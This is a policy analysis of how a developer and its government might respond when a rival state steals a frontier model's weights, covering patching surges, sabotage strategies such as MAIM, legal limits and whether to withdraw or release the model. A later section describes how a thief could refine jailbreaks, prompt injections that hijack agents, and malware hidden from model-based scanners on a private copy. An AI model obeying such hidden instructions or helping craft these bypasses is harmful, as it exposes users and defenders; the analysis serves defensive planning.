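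Epoch AI's interpretation fits the evidence best, though curl is an unusually hard test because other AI tools had already searched it for flaws. If Epoch AI is right, the rival in the example theft might gain less from finding new flaws than from turning known ones into working attacks. Defenders could then do much of the searching with commercially available models, without waiting for access to the stolen one. They would also have to install fixes faster, since the rival could attack any machine that was still unpatched.

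### How many of the thief's flaws the defenders would find

A patching surge helps only with flaws that defenders also find. Two studies from 2017 suggest that human bug hunters seldom find the same flaws. RAND's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, by Ablon and Bogart, found that within a year outsiders discovered and disclosed about 5.7% of the flaws in a private collection of more than 200 zero-day exploits. *Taking Stock*, by Herr, Schneier and Morris, put the rate at 15% to 20% a year, using flaws reported to software companies. The results differ partly because hackers who keep a collection choose flaws that others are unlikely to find.

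Two users of one model may overlap far more. The weights determine which code the model finds suspicious and which kinds of mistake it misses, so a defender with the same weights shares the thief's blind spots. The developer can also scan the same code many times. If one scan has a chance *p* of finding a given flaw, *k* independent scans find it with probability

*v* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

If *p* is 30%, defenders would find 30% of the flaws the thief finds with one scan and 83% with five. A developer with far more chips than the rival's cyber unit could run the extra scans.

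The real overlap could be lower. Some flaws are much harder to find than others, and repeated scans may keep missing them. The thief will use different instructions and tools and may study software that the defenders never look at, such as a weapons system whose code it has also stolen.

There is little direct evidence. Garrity found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them, which shows that others were finding some of the same flaws. But nobody knows whether they used Mythos, another model or no model.

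A developer could measure in a few days how much the flaws it finds overlap with those a thief would find. Two teams would search the same programs with the same model, without sharing notes. One would work as a thief might, using its own tools and a copy of the model with refusal training removed. If each team found 200 flaws and 120 were the same, the overlap would be 60%. That would also suggest about 333 findable flaws in total (200 × 200 / 120), though this is probably too low because both teams will tend to find the easy ones. Repeating the test with a public model would show how much of the surge could start without the stolen model.

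### A thief with a 30-day head start

The number of the thief's flaws that still work on a typical machine is roughly

*E* = *N* × (1 − *v* × *u*)

where *N* is the number of flaws the thief has found, *v* the share that defenders find too, and *u* the share of machines with the fix installed. If fixes come out *w* days after the theft's discovery and half of the remaining machines install them every *h* days, then on day *t*

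*u* = 1 − (½)^((*t* − *w*)/*h*)

Before day *w*, *u* is zero.

In the example theft, suppose the rival's 300 agents each find one serious flaw in the 30 days before the theft is discovered, and none afterwards. At an ordinary pace, fixes come out 30 days after discovery, and half of the unpatched machines install them every 30 days. In a surge, fixes come out 14 days after discovery, and half of the unpatched machines install them every week. These figures are invented.

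| Share of the thief's flaws that defenders find | Day 60, ordinary pace | Day 60, surge | Day 150, ordinary pace | Day 150, surge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 285 | 270 | 272 | 270 |
| 50% | 225 | 152 | 159 | 150 |
| 90% | 165 | 33 | 47 | 30 |

If the overlap is 10%, as the older studies would suggest, patching faster achieves almost nothing. If it is 90%, a patching surge leaves a fifth as many flaws on day 60 as patching at the ordinary pace. The overlap is therefore worth measuring before anyone has to plan around it.

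Installing fixes deserves at least as much effort as writing them. In the 90% case, patching at the ordinary pace cuts the number of working flaws, summed over all 150 days, by 48% compared with doing nothing. Speeding up only the writing of fixes raises the reduction to 57%, speeding up only installation raises it to 66%, and speeding up both raises it to 76%.

A thief needs only one flaw that works. If each has a 1% chance of opening a given network, 300 flaws give the thief a 95% chance of getting in. Patching half of them lowers that chance to 78%, and patching all but 30 lowers it to 26%. A patching surge that fixed half as many flaws would therefore do much less than half as much good. Networks that hold especially valuable secrets also need defences that work against unknown flaws, such as separating systems from each other and requiring a second login step.

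Patching also does nothing about break-ins that have already happened. By the time the first fixes come out on day 14, the rival will have had up to 44 days to use the flaws and install back doors. In the 2021 Microsoft Exchange break-ins, many servers still had hidden programs on them after their owners patched the original flaws, and the FBI got a court's permission to remove some of those programs. Owners should search their logs for earlier use of each flaw when they install the fix.

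The developer has had the model at least as long as the thief, so the thief won't necessarily have a head start in finding flaws. If the developer had scanned widely used software as soon as the model was good enough to find them, some fixes would have come out before the theft.

### Fixes that help attackers

Attackers can locate a flaw from its fix by comparing the old program with the new one, then attack machines that have not yet updated. This used to take skilled people days or weeks. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) reports that Mythos used 18 of 21 flaws in the core of the operating system to crash machines and built eight working exploits, the slowest in about 5.7 hours. From 18 Firefox security patches, it built eight exploits that could run an attacker's code.

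How much a surge of patches would help the rival by revealing flaws depends on the share of those flaws it already knows. If it knows 90%, most patches reveal nothing new, but if it knows only 10%, most reveal new flaws that it can exploit on every machine that updates late. A surge could make things worse for a few weeks if the rival knows few of the flaws and patches are installed slowly.

Maintainers can reduce the risk by first fixing products that update automatically, and by giving operators of essential systems the fix shortly before everyone else. They can also leave the technical explanation out of the announcement, though a capable model may not need it. Withholding fixes altogether would be worse if the overlap is high, because the rival could keep using the flaws and nobody else could defend against it.

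### Outages and the order of patching

Rushed fixes can also break the systems they protect. Microsoft's monthly update fixed about 1,400 flaws in October 2026, up from about 170 a year earlier, according to Stanciuc's *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (2026). The November update fixed more than 1,200. A security company's technology chief says in The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026) that emergency patches now go into essential systems within hours, often without full testing.

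On November 17, the NSA's internal network for classified information went down. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said some systems had not come back up after patches for the PHP flaws (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*). CBS News' *National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability* cites multiple sources who give the same cause. The NSA said only that the outage happened during scheduled routine maintenance. Both accounts could be true, since staff often install patches during maintenance.

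The evidence is weaker for the other outages that month. Stanciuc repeats a report, based on three anonymous sources, that bank executives and the NSA had privately told members of Congress that rushed fixes were to blame. But Microsoft traced its outage partly to a hidden defect in a network fix it had begun installing over the summer, and JPMorgan Chase blamed a software bug without saying where it came from.

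Even rare failures add up when many patches are released in a short time. If each of 1,200 patches had a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing an outage, and the chances were independent, the probability of at least one outage would be 70%. Owners can limit the damage by installing a patch on a small share of machines first, waiting a few hours and keeping a way to undo it. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its customers all at once and crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers.

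Defenders can also install fewer patches in a hurry. The Straits Times reports that of 100,000 flaws published in 2026, hackers were known to have exploited 1,363, or about 1.4%. That share would be too optimistic a guide after a weight theft, because the stolen model makes exploits easier to write and a careful spy's attacks may never be discovered. Still, patches for most flaws could wait for ordinary testing. During the PHP emergency, Sanabria advised patching websites open to the internet first and treating devices that no outsider could reach as low risk.

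### The warning about encryption

A stolen model might also find a weakness in an encryption method. Every program that uses the method would then have to change, and two computers can switch to a new method only if both support it. Some devices have the method built into their hardware.

The US government responded to discoveries of this kind on December 2, 2026, when the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use", according to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026). The agencies said these posed no "immediate and widespread threat". The NSA separately told the owners, operators and suppliers of the government's most sensitive networks to speed up their move to post-quantum encryption, which is designed to withstand future quantum computers. It wants them to remove several unapproved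 methods, including some that websites and software makers widely use.

The NSA's guidance doesn't say that anyone has broken major encryption protocols, and no company has announced a practical attack on them, so the headline of Tangermann (2026), *NSA Says AI Labs Have Broken Major Encryption Protocols*, is an overstatement. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and others publicly supported the faster move.

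The new methods may have weaknesses too. Days earlier, Anthropic had published theoretical results that lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices, the mathematics behind some of the new standards. It said the results had no practical consequences for today's systems. Matishak and Martin could not determine whether the government's warning referred to this work. The NSA left the lattice-based standards unchanged, which seems reasonable while nobody has a practical attack on them. But owners should choose equipment that lets them change the method again without replacing the hardware.

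Time is the larger problem. Adversaries are already storing encrypted messages to read later, according to the NSA. The cryptographer Michele Mosca's rule of thumb is that data is at risk if

*x* + *y* > *z*

where *x* is how long the data must stay secret, *y* how long the move to safe encryption takes and *z* how long until someone can break the old method. An executive order from June 2026 gives agencies until 2030 to change how their most important systems exchange encryption keys, until 2031 to change digital signatures and until 2035 to finish. For a secret that must last ten years on a system that changes in 2030, the old method would have to hold until 2040. If the rival broke it with the stolen model within five months, it could read everything it had recorded under that method, including messages sent before the theft.

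In those five months, owners could switch their most sensitive connections first and use longer keys where they cannot yet switch. The NSA suggests 3,072-bit RSA, a common encryption method with a longer key, as a stopgap. Longer keys slow known attacks but might not stop a new one, and they do not protect messages the rival has already copied. Agencies would have to assume the rival may eventually read those messages, and change any passwords, plans or identities in them that still matter.

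## Sabotaging the rival's AI project

Patching protects possible victims, but it leaves the rival with the model and the chips to run it. The developer's government could attack both through hacking, secret sabotage or, in the extreme case, military strikes.

### What saboteurs could still attack

Destroying the stolen weights is close to hopeless, because the rival can copy them as often as it likes. If it keeps ten copies in separate places and saboteurs have a 90% chance of finding and destroying each one, there is still a 65% chance that at least one survives (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Saboteurs would do better to attack what the rival needs to run the model widely or to build the next one.

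| Target | What an attack could slow | How the rival could recover | Effect on a hacking unit with one cabinet of chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centres | Large deployments and training | Move the work elsewhere and replace the chips | None, unless the attack hits its building |
| Power and cooling | The same, until repairs are complete | Repairs, backup generators, other sites | Almost none, since a generator can power one cabinet |
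| Training runs | The rival's next model | Restart from the last good checkpoint | None |
| Staff | Research and large engineering projects | Reassign people and let the stolen model do some of the work | Small |

Damage to a training run delays the rival by roughly the time since its last good checkpoint, plus the time it takes to find the problem. If the rival notices after three weeks, it loses a little over three weeks. To delay it by five months, saboteurs would have to succeed about seven times against engineers who were already looking for them. Attacks on staff have a precedent in the killing of several Iranian nuclear scientists by unknown attackers between 2010 and 2012, but an American executive order bans assassination, and such killings would encourage the rival to kill American researchers.

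An easier option is to make the rival distrust the model. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, suggests that a state could plant hidden flaws in an opponent's AI, or merely claim to have done so, to keep the opponent from using it for sensitive work. The developer could hint that someone had tampered with the stolen copy. This might delay the model's use in military planning, where bad answers are hard to spot, but it would do little to deter a hacking unit, which can test whether each attack program works.

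### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The best-known strategy for AI sabotage is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They expect states to treat a rival's bid for superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, as a threat to their survival. The rival could use such an AI to dominate everyone else, or lose control of it and endanger everyone. They also think that AI projects are relatively easy to sabotage. They conclude that states will attack a threatening project before it succeeds and that, knowing this, no state will dare to race for dominance.

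The attacks form a ladder, on which a state moves up only if the milder steps fail:

1. Espionage, to learn what the rival is doing.
2. Covert sabotage, such as secretly degrading a training run.
3. Open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply.
4. Physical attacks on data centres.
5. Wider hostilities, including threats to targets that have nothing to do with AI.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, propose ways to keep this arrangement stable. States would make the escalation ladder clear in advance, tie sabotage to specific national security interests and keep talking about which developments they would not tolerate. They would also avoid protecting their projects so heavily that rivals think they are preparing a bid for dominance. Eventually, inspections would replace some of the spying.

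MAIM fits the example theft poorly because it threatens to make a project fail before it is complete, and the stolen model already works. The strategy could still apply to what the rival does next. The rival could use thousands of copies of the stolen model to design better AI without human help, which Hendrycks and colleagues call an "intelligence recursion". That would require large data centres, which saboteurs could find.

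Delaney points out that a state may see no need to attack the leader's data centres if it can still steal the leader's models.

MAIM also conflicts with protecting weights. Delaney lists not pursuing SL5 among the policies that would make MAIM work better, because rivals could then see into each other's projects and disrupt them by hacking instead of bombing. But the most capable states can also steal weights from a developer without SL5 security. Giving up that protection to make sabotage easier seems a bad trade, especially since inspections could provide some of the same visibility without exposing the weights.

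### Objections and replies

Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* criticises the whole strategy. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, Wildeford and Delaney doubt that one state could gain a decisive advantage when the United States and China are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that fully automated research could turn a small lead into an overwhelming one. Even if they are right, a rival that steals a model only catches up with the developer, so the developer's government has less reason to attack than MAIM assumes, unless the rival has far more chips or is about to automate its research.

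Another objection is that governments may not be able to tell when to act. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that the strategy depends on observing rivals' progress, which is harder than its proponents admit. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from MIRI, a research institute that favours halting frontier AI development, adds that even developers cannot predict what their next model will be able to do. It also argues that the case for inspections is circular, because states are supposed to obtain inspections by threatening sabotage but need inspections to know when to carry out the threat.

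Hendrycks and Khoja reply that intelligence agencies already spy on rival projects, and that in most forecasts automated research takes months or years to produce superintelligence. They say poor visibility is a danger of the race itself, and that MAIM at least tries to reduce this danger. This is a reasonable answer for a huge training project, but it doesn't help with a stolen model, which needs no training and can run in one room.

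Critics also complain that MAIM lacks a clear red line. Progress towards automated research is gradual, so a state could advance in steps that each seem too small to justify an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja think that a large fleet of AIs doing fully autonomous research is a clear enough line, and that some ambiguity can help. For example, American generals have never said exactly which cyberattack would bring a nuclear response, yet no rival has taken down the US power grid.

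Weight theft would make a clearer red line than research progress, because a theft either happened or did not. MIRI distinguishes deterrence by denial, which convinces a state that its plan will fail, from deterrence by punishment, which convinces it that the consequences would outweigh the gains even if the plan succeeded. But sabotage after a theft comes too late for denial, so the threat of it would work only as punishment. Like sanctions, it would deter only a thief that expects to be caught and punished.

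The rival can also disperse and harden its projects. Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the data centres needed for frontier development are too large and hot to bury easily, and that hardening them takes time and money that the rival would rather spend on research. Both points can be true, because a few strikes might set back the largest training runs for months while leaving plenty of places to run a finished model.

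War games give some support to the sceptics. MIRI reports that players representing the United States and China often covertly sabotaged each other's projects, and that both projects continued more slowly. In the games observed by the time of the essay, not even physical strikes had stopped AI development, though the sample was small.

Delaney roughly estimates a 70% chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to disempower it, a 60% chance that China would then attack effectively enough to delay American AI by at least six months, and a 60% chance that the United States would back down. Multiplying these gives the whole argument about a 25% chance. These are one researcher's guesses about a different situation, in which China is the saboteur. But six months is also the rival's gap in the example theft, and Delaney is far from sure that sabotage would cause that long a delay,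 even with a superintelligence at stake.

### The theft in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in April 2025, includes a weight theft followed by sabotage. In the scenario, Chinese spies steal Agent-2, the best model of the fictional American company OpenBrain, in February 2027. The transfer takes less than two hours. Another AI notices it the same morning, so the American government does not lose the 30 days it loses in the example theft.

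The president orders cyberattacks on DeepCent, the fictional Chinese company that receives the model, but they do no serious immediate damage. Both countries then move military forces around Taiwan, and DeepCent hurries to get the model running.

This outcome depends on several assumptions about the preceding months. From mid-2026, the Chinese government merges the country's AI research and sends more than 80% of new chips to one site beside a nuclear power plant. By the time of the theft, the site holds 40% of China's computing power for AI. Its operators have cut it off from outside networks and separated its internal systems from one another. The American hackers therefore face a site that is already defended, and nothing in the story suggests they had gained access beforehand.

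China's chip shortage hurts DeepCent more than the cyberattacks do. By August, DeepCent has deployed the stolen model and trained it further, but it progresses at half OpenBrain's pace, mainly because it has less computing power. Fear of American hacking also leads China to keep chips at poorly protected sites out of its main project.

The episode illustrates how sabotage could fail, but it is not evidence that it would. Its authors say they are highly uncertain and that their forecasts are much less grounded after 2026. Public information about China in late 2026 also doesn't closely match the scenario. Several Chinese companies still compete, some have relied on rented chips abroad, and Epoch AI's estimate for the site in Horinger suggests that China's largest data centres are well behind America's. Scattered, poorly protected sites would be easier to disrupt than the single fortified site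 in the scenario, though harder to disrupt all at once.

### Stuxnet and the 2025 strikes on Iran

Stuxnet is the best-documented case of sabotage by software. The program, which experts widely attribute to the United States and Israel, got into Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz even though the plant had no internet connection. It damaged centrifuges used to enrich uranium while showing the operators normal readings.

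In December 2010, the Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, estimated that Stuxnet might have destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges at Natanz in late 2009 or early 2010. Iran had installed almost 9,000 there, which fits MIRI's figure of 11%. Nobody knows the exact number destroyed, partly because Iran's centrifuges often broke for other reasons.

Estimates of the delay differ even more. American officials told the *New York Times* that Stuxnet and related operations had set Iran back by 18 months to two years. Ivanka Barzashka argued in the *RUSI Journal* in 2013 that the effect was small and temporary, because Iran's uranium enrichment capacity grew during the attacks. Iran also improved its security after discovering the attacks. The longer estimate deserves some scepticism, because the officials had an interest in describing the operation as a success,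 while Barzashka used the inspectors' public figures.

A delay of 18 months would be three times the lead in the example theft. But Stuxnet took years to prepare. Researchers at the security company Symantec found signs that work on it had begun by 2005, at least three years before the damage the institute estimated. When the developer in the example theft discovers the intrusion, only 150 days remain. A government could use sabotage in that time only if it already had access to the right systems.

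The table assumes that sabotage completely stops the rival from using the stolen model, which is optimistic. The model loses value at the same rate as in the earlier examples.

| Sabotage begins | Share of the model's total value lost in a 30-day stoppage | Share lost in a 60-day stoppage |
|---|---|---|
| On the day of discovery | 25% | 44% |
| 60 days later | 14% | 22% |
| 120 days later | 3% | 3% |

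Partial damage would achieve less. If saboteurs destroyed 11% of the 400,000 chips that the rival has at home in the chip-supply example, and the rival protected its ordinary services, the number of copies of the stolen model would fall from 781 to 93. But the rival gains 20,000 chips a month, so it would replace the lost 44,000 in a little over two months. It could also restore the copies at once by taking chips from other work. If the damage fell at random, a hacking unit with one cabinet would have an 89% chance of escaping it. With a second cabinet elsewhere, the unit's chance of keeping at least one would be about 99%.

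Bombing is faster but may not be more decisive. In June 2025, American aircraft struck three Iranian nuclear sites. In a leaked early assessment, the Defense Intelligence Agency estimated that the strikes had delayed Iran's nuclear program by only months, while the Pentagon later estimated one to two years. Afterwards, international inspectors could not verify the location of about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. Model weights are far easier to hide than uranium, and a rival that loses most of its copies can make more from any that survive.

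### Escalation and retaliation

Retaliation by Iran was much less to be feared than retaliation by a nuclear power would be. Mazarr, who co-wrote RAND's 2025 critique of MAIM, warns of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror" in which each side watches the other anxiously and might start a war over a misreading. Hendrycks and Khoja blame such risks on the race for superintelligence and say that an escalation ladder known to both sides would give them time to stop. A state that has agreed on the steps is indeed less likely to mistake a small cyberattack for the start of a war. But a ladder also makes it easier to start escalating, and leaders who have started may find it humiliating to stop.

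A RAND paper quoted in the newsletter Import AI finds that preventive attack is most likely if leaders expect advanced AI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also think the first state to develop it will keep its lead. A theft could push leaders towards those beliefs when they have the least time to check them.

Some American analysts already want the government to prepare for attacks on rival AI projects. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, recommends an exercise on when and how the United States might intervene to stop China from developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that matches people at a wide variety of tasks. The OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, says the report suggests military strikes and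 that critics widely called the idea reckless. Holding an exercise is not reckless, and might well persuade officials that strikes are a bad idea. CNAS also advises preparing to steal AGI technology if China gets it first, which would make it awkward to treat China's theft as grounds for war.

Data centres have already become military targets. In March 2026, Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its conflict with the United States. But that war was already under way, so the attack provides little evidence of how China would respond if a war began with strikes on its own territory.

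Even sabotage carried out only online could provoke immediate retaliation, because the rival in the example theft holds a model that is unusually good at hacking. In the patching example, the rival has 300 serious flaws ready to exploit on the day of discovery, and even the most successful patching surge takes 60 days to cut that number to 33. Waiting until then would make retaliation much less dangerous, but only a quarter of the stolen model's value would remain for sabotage to reduce.

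Other RAND researchers prefer to make attacks less useful. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making the AI industry more resilient and preparing to counter the military uses of a rival's AI. Mazarr suggests that both governments promise not to attack each other's AI projects, while dispersing and protecting their own. Such a promise would be hard to trust soon after a theft, but preparing for the rival's attacks requires no trust and works even if the stolen model stays hidden.

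### What the law allows

The UN Charter forbids states from using force against each other, except in self-defence against an armed attack or with the Security Council's approval. Lawyers broadly agree that a cyberattack counts as force if it does damage comparable to that of a physical attack. The first *Tallinn Manual*, published in 2013, considered Stuxnet a use of force, and some of its experts thought it serious enough to be an armed attack.

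Copying weights destroys nothing, so it is very unlikely to count as an armed attack that would justify force in return. The traditional test for using force before an attack requires a threat so immediate that it leaves no choice of means. This test dates from a dispute over a British raid on the American steamer *Caroline* in 1837. The United States could argue that the rival was about to use the model for an armed attack, but a model that might help with an attack some months later does not meet the test.

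Hendrycks and Khoja argue that pursuing total dominance through superintelligence can be considered an act of war, which would make sabotage self-defence. They expect norms to shift towards accepting this as governments understand the danger, but existing law does not recognise a right to sabotage on these grounds.

Sabotage that breaks nothing, such as slowing down a training run, may not count as a use of force. It could still be illegal if it violates the rival's sovereignty, but governments disagree about whether it would. The United States could defend it as a countermeasure only if the theft had broken international law, and it is doubtful that espionage does. Even then, the sabotage would have to be proportionate and aim to make the rival comply with its obligations, so sabotage meant to punish the theft would not qualify.

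American law is less of an obstacle to covert action. The president can authorise it through a written finding and must normally inform the intelligence committees in Congress. That process is quick enough for the example theft, but it does not make the operation legal under international law.

### The intelligence that sabotage would cost

To disrupt the rival's computers, an agency usually has to use the same access it was using to watch them. The rival will then search its network, close the way in and move the model. American agencies have disagreed before about whether to disrupt a target or keep watching it. In 2008, the US military shut down an online forum that the CIA and the Saudi government had set up to watch extremists, the *Washington Post* later reported. The military believed that fighters were using the forum to plan attacks on Americans in Iraq, while the CIA thought the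 intelligence it provided was worth more than shutting it down. The operation also accidentally disrupted more than 300 servers in Saudi Arabia, Germany and Texas.

After a weight theft, the same access could reveal where the rival runs the model, whether it has passed the weights to an ally and which software flaws it has found. The list of flaws could be more useful than a temporary stoppage. In the patching example, if defenders find only 10% of the rival's 300 flaws on their own, a surge leaves 270 exploitable after 60 days. If an agency could copy the full list, the same surge would leave about three. The rival might become suspicious when all the flaws it had found were fixed, but the developer's own scans would be a plausible explanation.

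Sabotage becomes easier to justify if the agency is about to lose its access anyway, or if it learns that the rival is preparing an attack on something like a hospital network or a power grid. In the second case, the government could disrupt only the machines involved in the attack, which would give the rival less reason to retaliate than sabotaging its whole AI project.

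## Releasing, restricting or retiring the stolen model

Even if sabotage slows the rival, the developer has to decide what to do with its own copy of the model. That copy works as well as it did before the theft, and the developer still controls who can use it.

| Option | What it could achieve after a theft | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Carry on as planned | Doesn't alert the rival that the developer knows | Customers may rely on a model whose weaknesses the rival has studied |
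| Widen access for defenders | More organisations can look for flaws the rival might exploit | Every new user is another possible leak |
| Release it to everyone, with safeguards | Smaller organisations get it too | Criminals can try to get past the safeguards |
| Publish the weights | Any defender with enough chips can use it freely | So can any criminal, permanently |
| Withdraw it | Nobody depends on a compromised model | Defenders lose it and the rival keeps it |

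The developer can combine these options, for instance by withdrawing the model from risky uses while giving more defenders access. Carrying on as planned makes most sense for the few days when investigators may be watching the intruder, because a sudden withdrawal would show the intruder that the developer knows about the theft.

### Practising attacks on a private copy

A criminal who wants to get past the safeguards on a commercial model has to experiment on the developer's service, where the developer can notice the attempts, close the account and fix the weakness. Someone with the weights can experiment in private for as long as they like, then use only the attacks that work. The rival doesn't need these attacks to get the model's help, because it can remove the safeguards from its own copy, but it could use them against other people:

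- It could hijack customers' agents. An agent that reads email or web pages may follow instructions that an attacker has hidden there, such as an order to send out private files.
- It could give criminals jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to do what its safeguards forbid. The criminals could then misuse the developer's service without ever having the weights.
- It could hide malware from defenders who use the model to search for it, by changing the malware until its own copy no longer notices it.

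How much protection the developer loses depends on what else the thief took. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), GPT-6 Astra is protected against hackers by training to refuse harmful requests, separate classifiers that screen for misuse, and later detection of abuse. In OpenAI's jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests for help with hacking. If the classifiers caught 95% of the requests that the model did not refuse (an invented figure), about four in 1,000 attempts would succeed (0.085 × 0.05). If a thief practised on the stolen weights and found an attack that always got past the refusal training, 50 in 1,000 would succeed, about 12 times as many. A thief who had also stolen the classifiers could practise against them too.

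### Whether the attacks work on other models

An attack designed on the stolen copy should work on the same weights in the developer's service, unless a separate filter stops it, but it may not work on a different model. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou et al., 2023) took attacks designed on small models with public weights and tried them on commercial ones. The attacks succeeded on up to 88% of test requests to GPT-3.5 and 54% to GPT-4, but only 2% to Claude 2. The researchers suspected that GPT-3.5 did badly partly because one of the small models had been trained on ChatGPT's answers.

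Those models are long obsolete, so the percentages can't be applied to today's safeguards. But a 2024 study by Schaeffer and colleagues also suggests that attacks work best on models closely related to the one they were designed on. The study tested image-based attacks on more than 40 models that read both images and text, and the attacks rarely worked on a model other than the one they were designed on. The exceptions were mostly different checkpoints of the same model and models with nearly identical training. Attacks designed on several models closely related to the target worked better, so a thief who took earlier checkpoints along with the final weights would have an advantage.

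Training the stolen model a little further would probably not protect the developer's customers for long against attacks developed using the stolen weights. A successor trained from a new random start should be safer, but the developer would still need to test it against those attacks.

Replacing the stolen model is most justified where it reads text from strangers and can do serious damage, for example as an agent with access to a company's email or payments. An older, less capable model may be better there until a successor is ready, provided that the thief didn't take it too and it doesn't share most of its training with the stolen model. In the example theft, the developer would lose little by doing this because no customer depends on the unreleased model yet.

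The case for withdrawing the model is weaker where outsiders can barely reach it. A software company that scans its own code on machines without internet access faces little risk from a hijacked agent. It should not assume that code is safe because the model found no flaws, since the rival may know which flaws the model misses. But withdrawing the model from such companies would hinder the patching surge without taking anything away from the rival.

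### Are safeguards pointless once a rival has the model?

If a hostile state can use the model without restrictions, the developer's safeguards may seem only to inconvenience honest customers. OpenAI did warn that Astra's safeguards would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive work. It also estimated, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), that monitoring its models during training and testing added roughly 20% to the computing power they used.

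But this argument is wrong because the theft gives the model to one rival state, not to everyone. Suppose that 1,000 criminal groups would each do one unit of harm with the model if they could, and that safeguards keep out 900 of them. If the rival does 50 units of harm, the theft raises the total from 100 to 150. Removing the safeguards as well would raise it to 1,050. If the rival did 5,000 units of harm instead, the safeguards would prevent a smaller share of the total, but they would still prevent 900 units.

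Companies designed many of their safeguards to stop people with far fewer resources than a state. In an international review of AI safety, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. A state with its own weapons scientists gains less from such help than a novice does, so a state's theft of the model is a poor reason to give novices the same help.

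Anthropic used similar reasoning when it narrowed its security standard in May 2025. According to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's main worry about chemical and biological weapons was that large numbers of people might use a model without safeguards. It thought a universal jailbreak, which works on many kinds of request, was more likely than theft to cause this. But a thief can use stolen weights to look for a universal jailbreak and then publish it, so theft is a reason to strengthen the filters on the developer's service.

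If the rival state shares the model with contractors or sells access to criminals, the distinction between the state and everyone else becomes less clear. Even then, the developer should estimate how many people still lack the model before relaxing any restrictions.

### If the thief publishes the weights

Publication would give the model to anyone with enough chips. The example model needs 11 Nvidia B300s, each of which has 288 gigabytes of memory and cost $7.19 an hour in November 2026. Together they would cost about $79 an hour and could run 16 agents. An organised criminal group could easily afford that. For people with less money, someone would probably soon offer cheap access to a copy without safeguards.

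Once the weights were public, the developer's safeguards would do much less to limit serious misuse, though they would still stop some people who try the most convenient service first and give up when it refuses. The first filters to relax would be those that mainly hinder defenders, since any capable attacker could avoid them by using the published copy. There would also be more reason to replace the model in customers' agents, because anyone could practise attacks on it.

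The developer might even publish the weights itself at this point, so that defenders don't have to trust a copy the thief may have tampered with. But it could get most of that benefit by publishing only a hash of its weights, which people could use to check the leaked file.

Publishing the model first, to end the rival's exclusive use of it, would be a mistake in the example theft. Thousands of other attackers would get the model while most of the flaws it can find are still unpatched. Sharing the model privately with defenders brings much of the benefit of publishing and can be stopped.

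### What the safety frameworks allow

The leading developers have published frameworks that set out when a model needs stronger safeguards. They wrote these frameworks with competing AI companies in mind, so applying them to a thief requires some interpretation.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has the clearest clause on when a developer may lower its requirements. OpenAI may do so if it can "rigorously confirm" that another frontier developer has developed or released a system with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards. It must also judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer".

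A secret theft would probably not meet these conditions. The rival copied the model instead of developing it and hasn't released it, though OpenAI could argue that a state project that trains the copy further has developed its own system. Confirming this would be difficult, and announcing the change would reveal that OpenAI knew about the theft. Relaxing safeguards for everyone would also increase overall risk while criminals lack the model. If the rival publishes the weights, the clause fits much better, but OpenAI would still have to meet the other conditions.

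The framework also has a less visible route, because OpenAI's safety advisers consider the "baseline risk" from other organisations' models when they decide whether safeguards are sufficient. A copy run by the rival could count towards that baseline, and the framework does not attach the same conditions to the advisers' judgement.

Soon after OpenAI published the clause about other developers, Fortune (2025) reported criticism of it. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it would revise the framework, so the wording may change.

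Anthropic's policy, in the version effective from July 8, 2026, has no equivalent clause on lowering safeguards, but some of its promises depend on competitors. If Anthropic is clearly ahead with a "highly capable" model, it promises to delay development and release until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". A theft could suddenly end that lead and release the company from the promise. But "highly capable" refers roughly to models that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress, so a model that is only very good at hacking would not qualify. Anthropic also says it may pause in other circumstances, and its plan to maintain its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons doesn't depend on competitors.

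Google DeepMind's approach is looser. Its 2025 *Frontier Safety Framework* says that whether the company adopts its own measures may depend on whether other organisations in the field adopt similar ones. A state that steals weights is unlikely to do so, so Google DeepMind could cite a theft as a reason to relax its measures, but the wording doesn't require it to.

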